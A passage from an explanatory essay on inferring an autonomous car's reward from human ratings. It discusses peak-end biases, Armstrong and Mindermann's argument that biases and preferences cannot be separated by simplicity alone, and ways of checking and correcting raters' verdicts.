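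Even if an agent learns a minimum perfectly, only the first close pass counts, as it does for an agent trained on peak-end verdicts. A car that has already hit a cyclist would have no reason to avoid a parked van. A sum with a steep v avoids this problem, which is a strong practical argument for correcting the rule even where the rater is right to emphasize the worst moment.

### Telling a bias from a preference

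Suppose a rater gives −4 to a slow clip with one dangerous step in the middle, and −4 to another with eight. Perhaps the rater wants the agent to avoid every dangerous step but loses count. Perhaps the rater cares only about the worst moment and the ending, and has reported that accurately. Or perhaps the rater enjoys danger and gives the exact opposite of an honest score. All three explanations fit, and more ratings of the same kind won't rule out any of them.

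Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this more generally for people's actions. They split a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Ratings are a kind of behaviour, so ratings alone can't separate what the rater wants from the rater's biases.

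A learner can't separate people's biases from their preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. One of the simplest is that people want to do exactly what they do, which makes every bias a preference. Another, about as simple, is that they want the opposite and choose what they want least. A realistic account is more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which say what counts as reasonable and can't come from observation. The three conditions for adding up moments are assumptions of this kind.

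Moment-by-moment ratings can still narrow the choice. Raters could move a slider while they watch the clip with eight dangerous steps. If the slider drops to −8 at the first step but barely moves at the last, they have grown used to the danger. If it drops to −8 at every step, they noticed each one but left the repetition out of their verdict. Someone other than the rater can also supply these ratings. In the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the peak and ending of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings.

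The slider can't show whether leaving out the repetition was a mistake. A designer could test this by showing raters the two clips side by side and pointing out that they differ only in the number of dangerous steps. Kahneman and colleagues report unpublished experiments in which people who chose between descriptions of a shorter and a longer painful episode almost always rejected the extra pain. Most people who rated such descriptions one at a time in Varey and Kahneman's study did not. If raters change their verdict after comparing the clips, the designer has good reason to treat the first verdict as an error, but if they stand by it, it looks more like a preference.

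Treating the second answer as the true one is itself a normative assumption, and it could be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases. Raters also can't correct for a risk they don't know about. In the case of the blind bend, a designer would do better to replay the overtaking a thousand times in a simulator and tell the raters how often the car crashed.

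Correction also gives the designer power over the result. Kahneman and colleagues say that their findings don't justify paternalism, and they mention the value of freedom and the risk that people will abuse the power to overrule others. To measure past experiences, they suggest asking separately how long the episode lasted and how bad it was on average, then combining the answers, which keeps the correction visible. If a rater reports eight dangerous steps averaging about −8 each, the designer can multiply the two numbers to get a total of about −64, and the rater can object if that total seems wrong.
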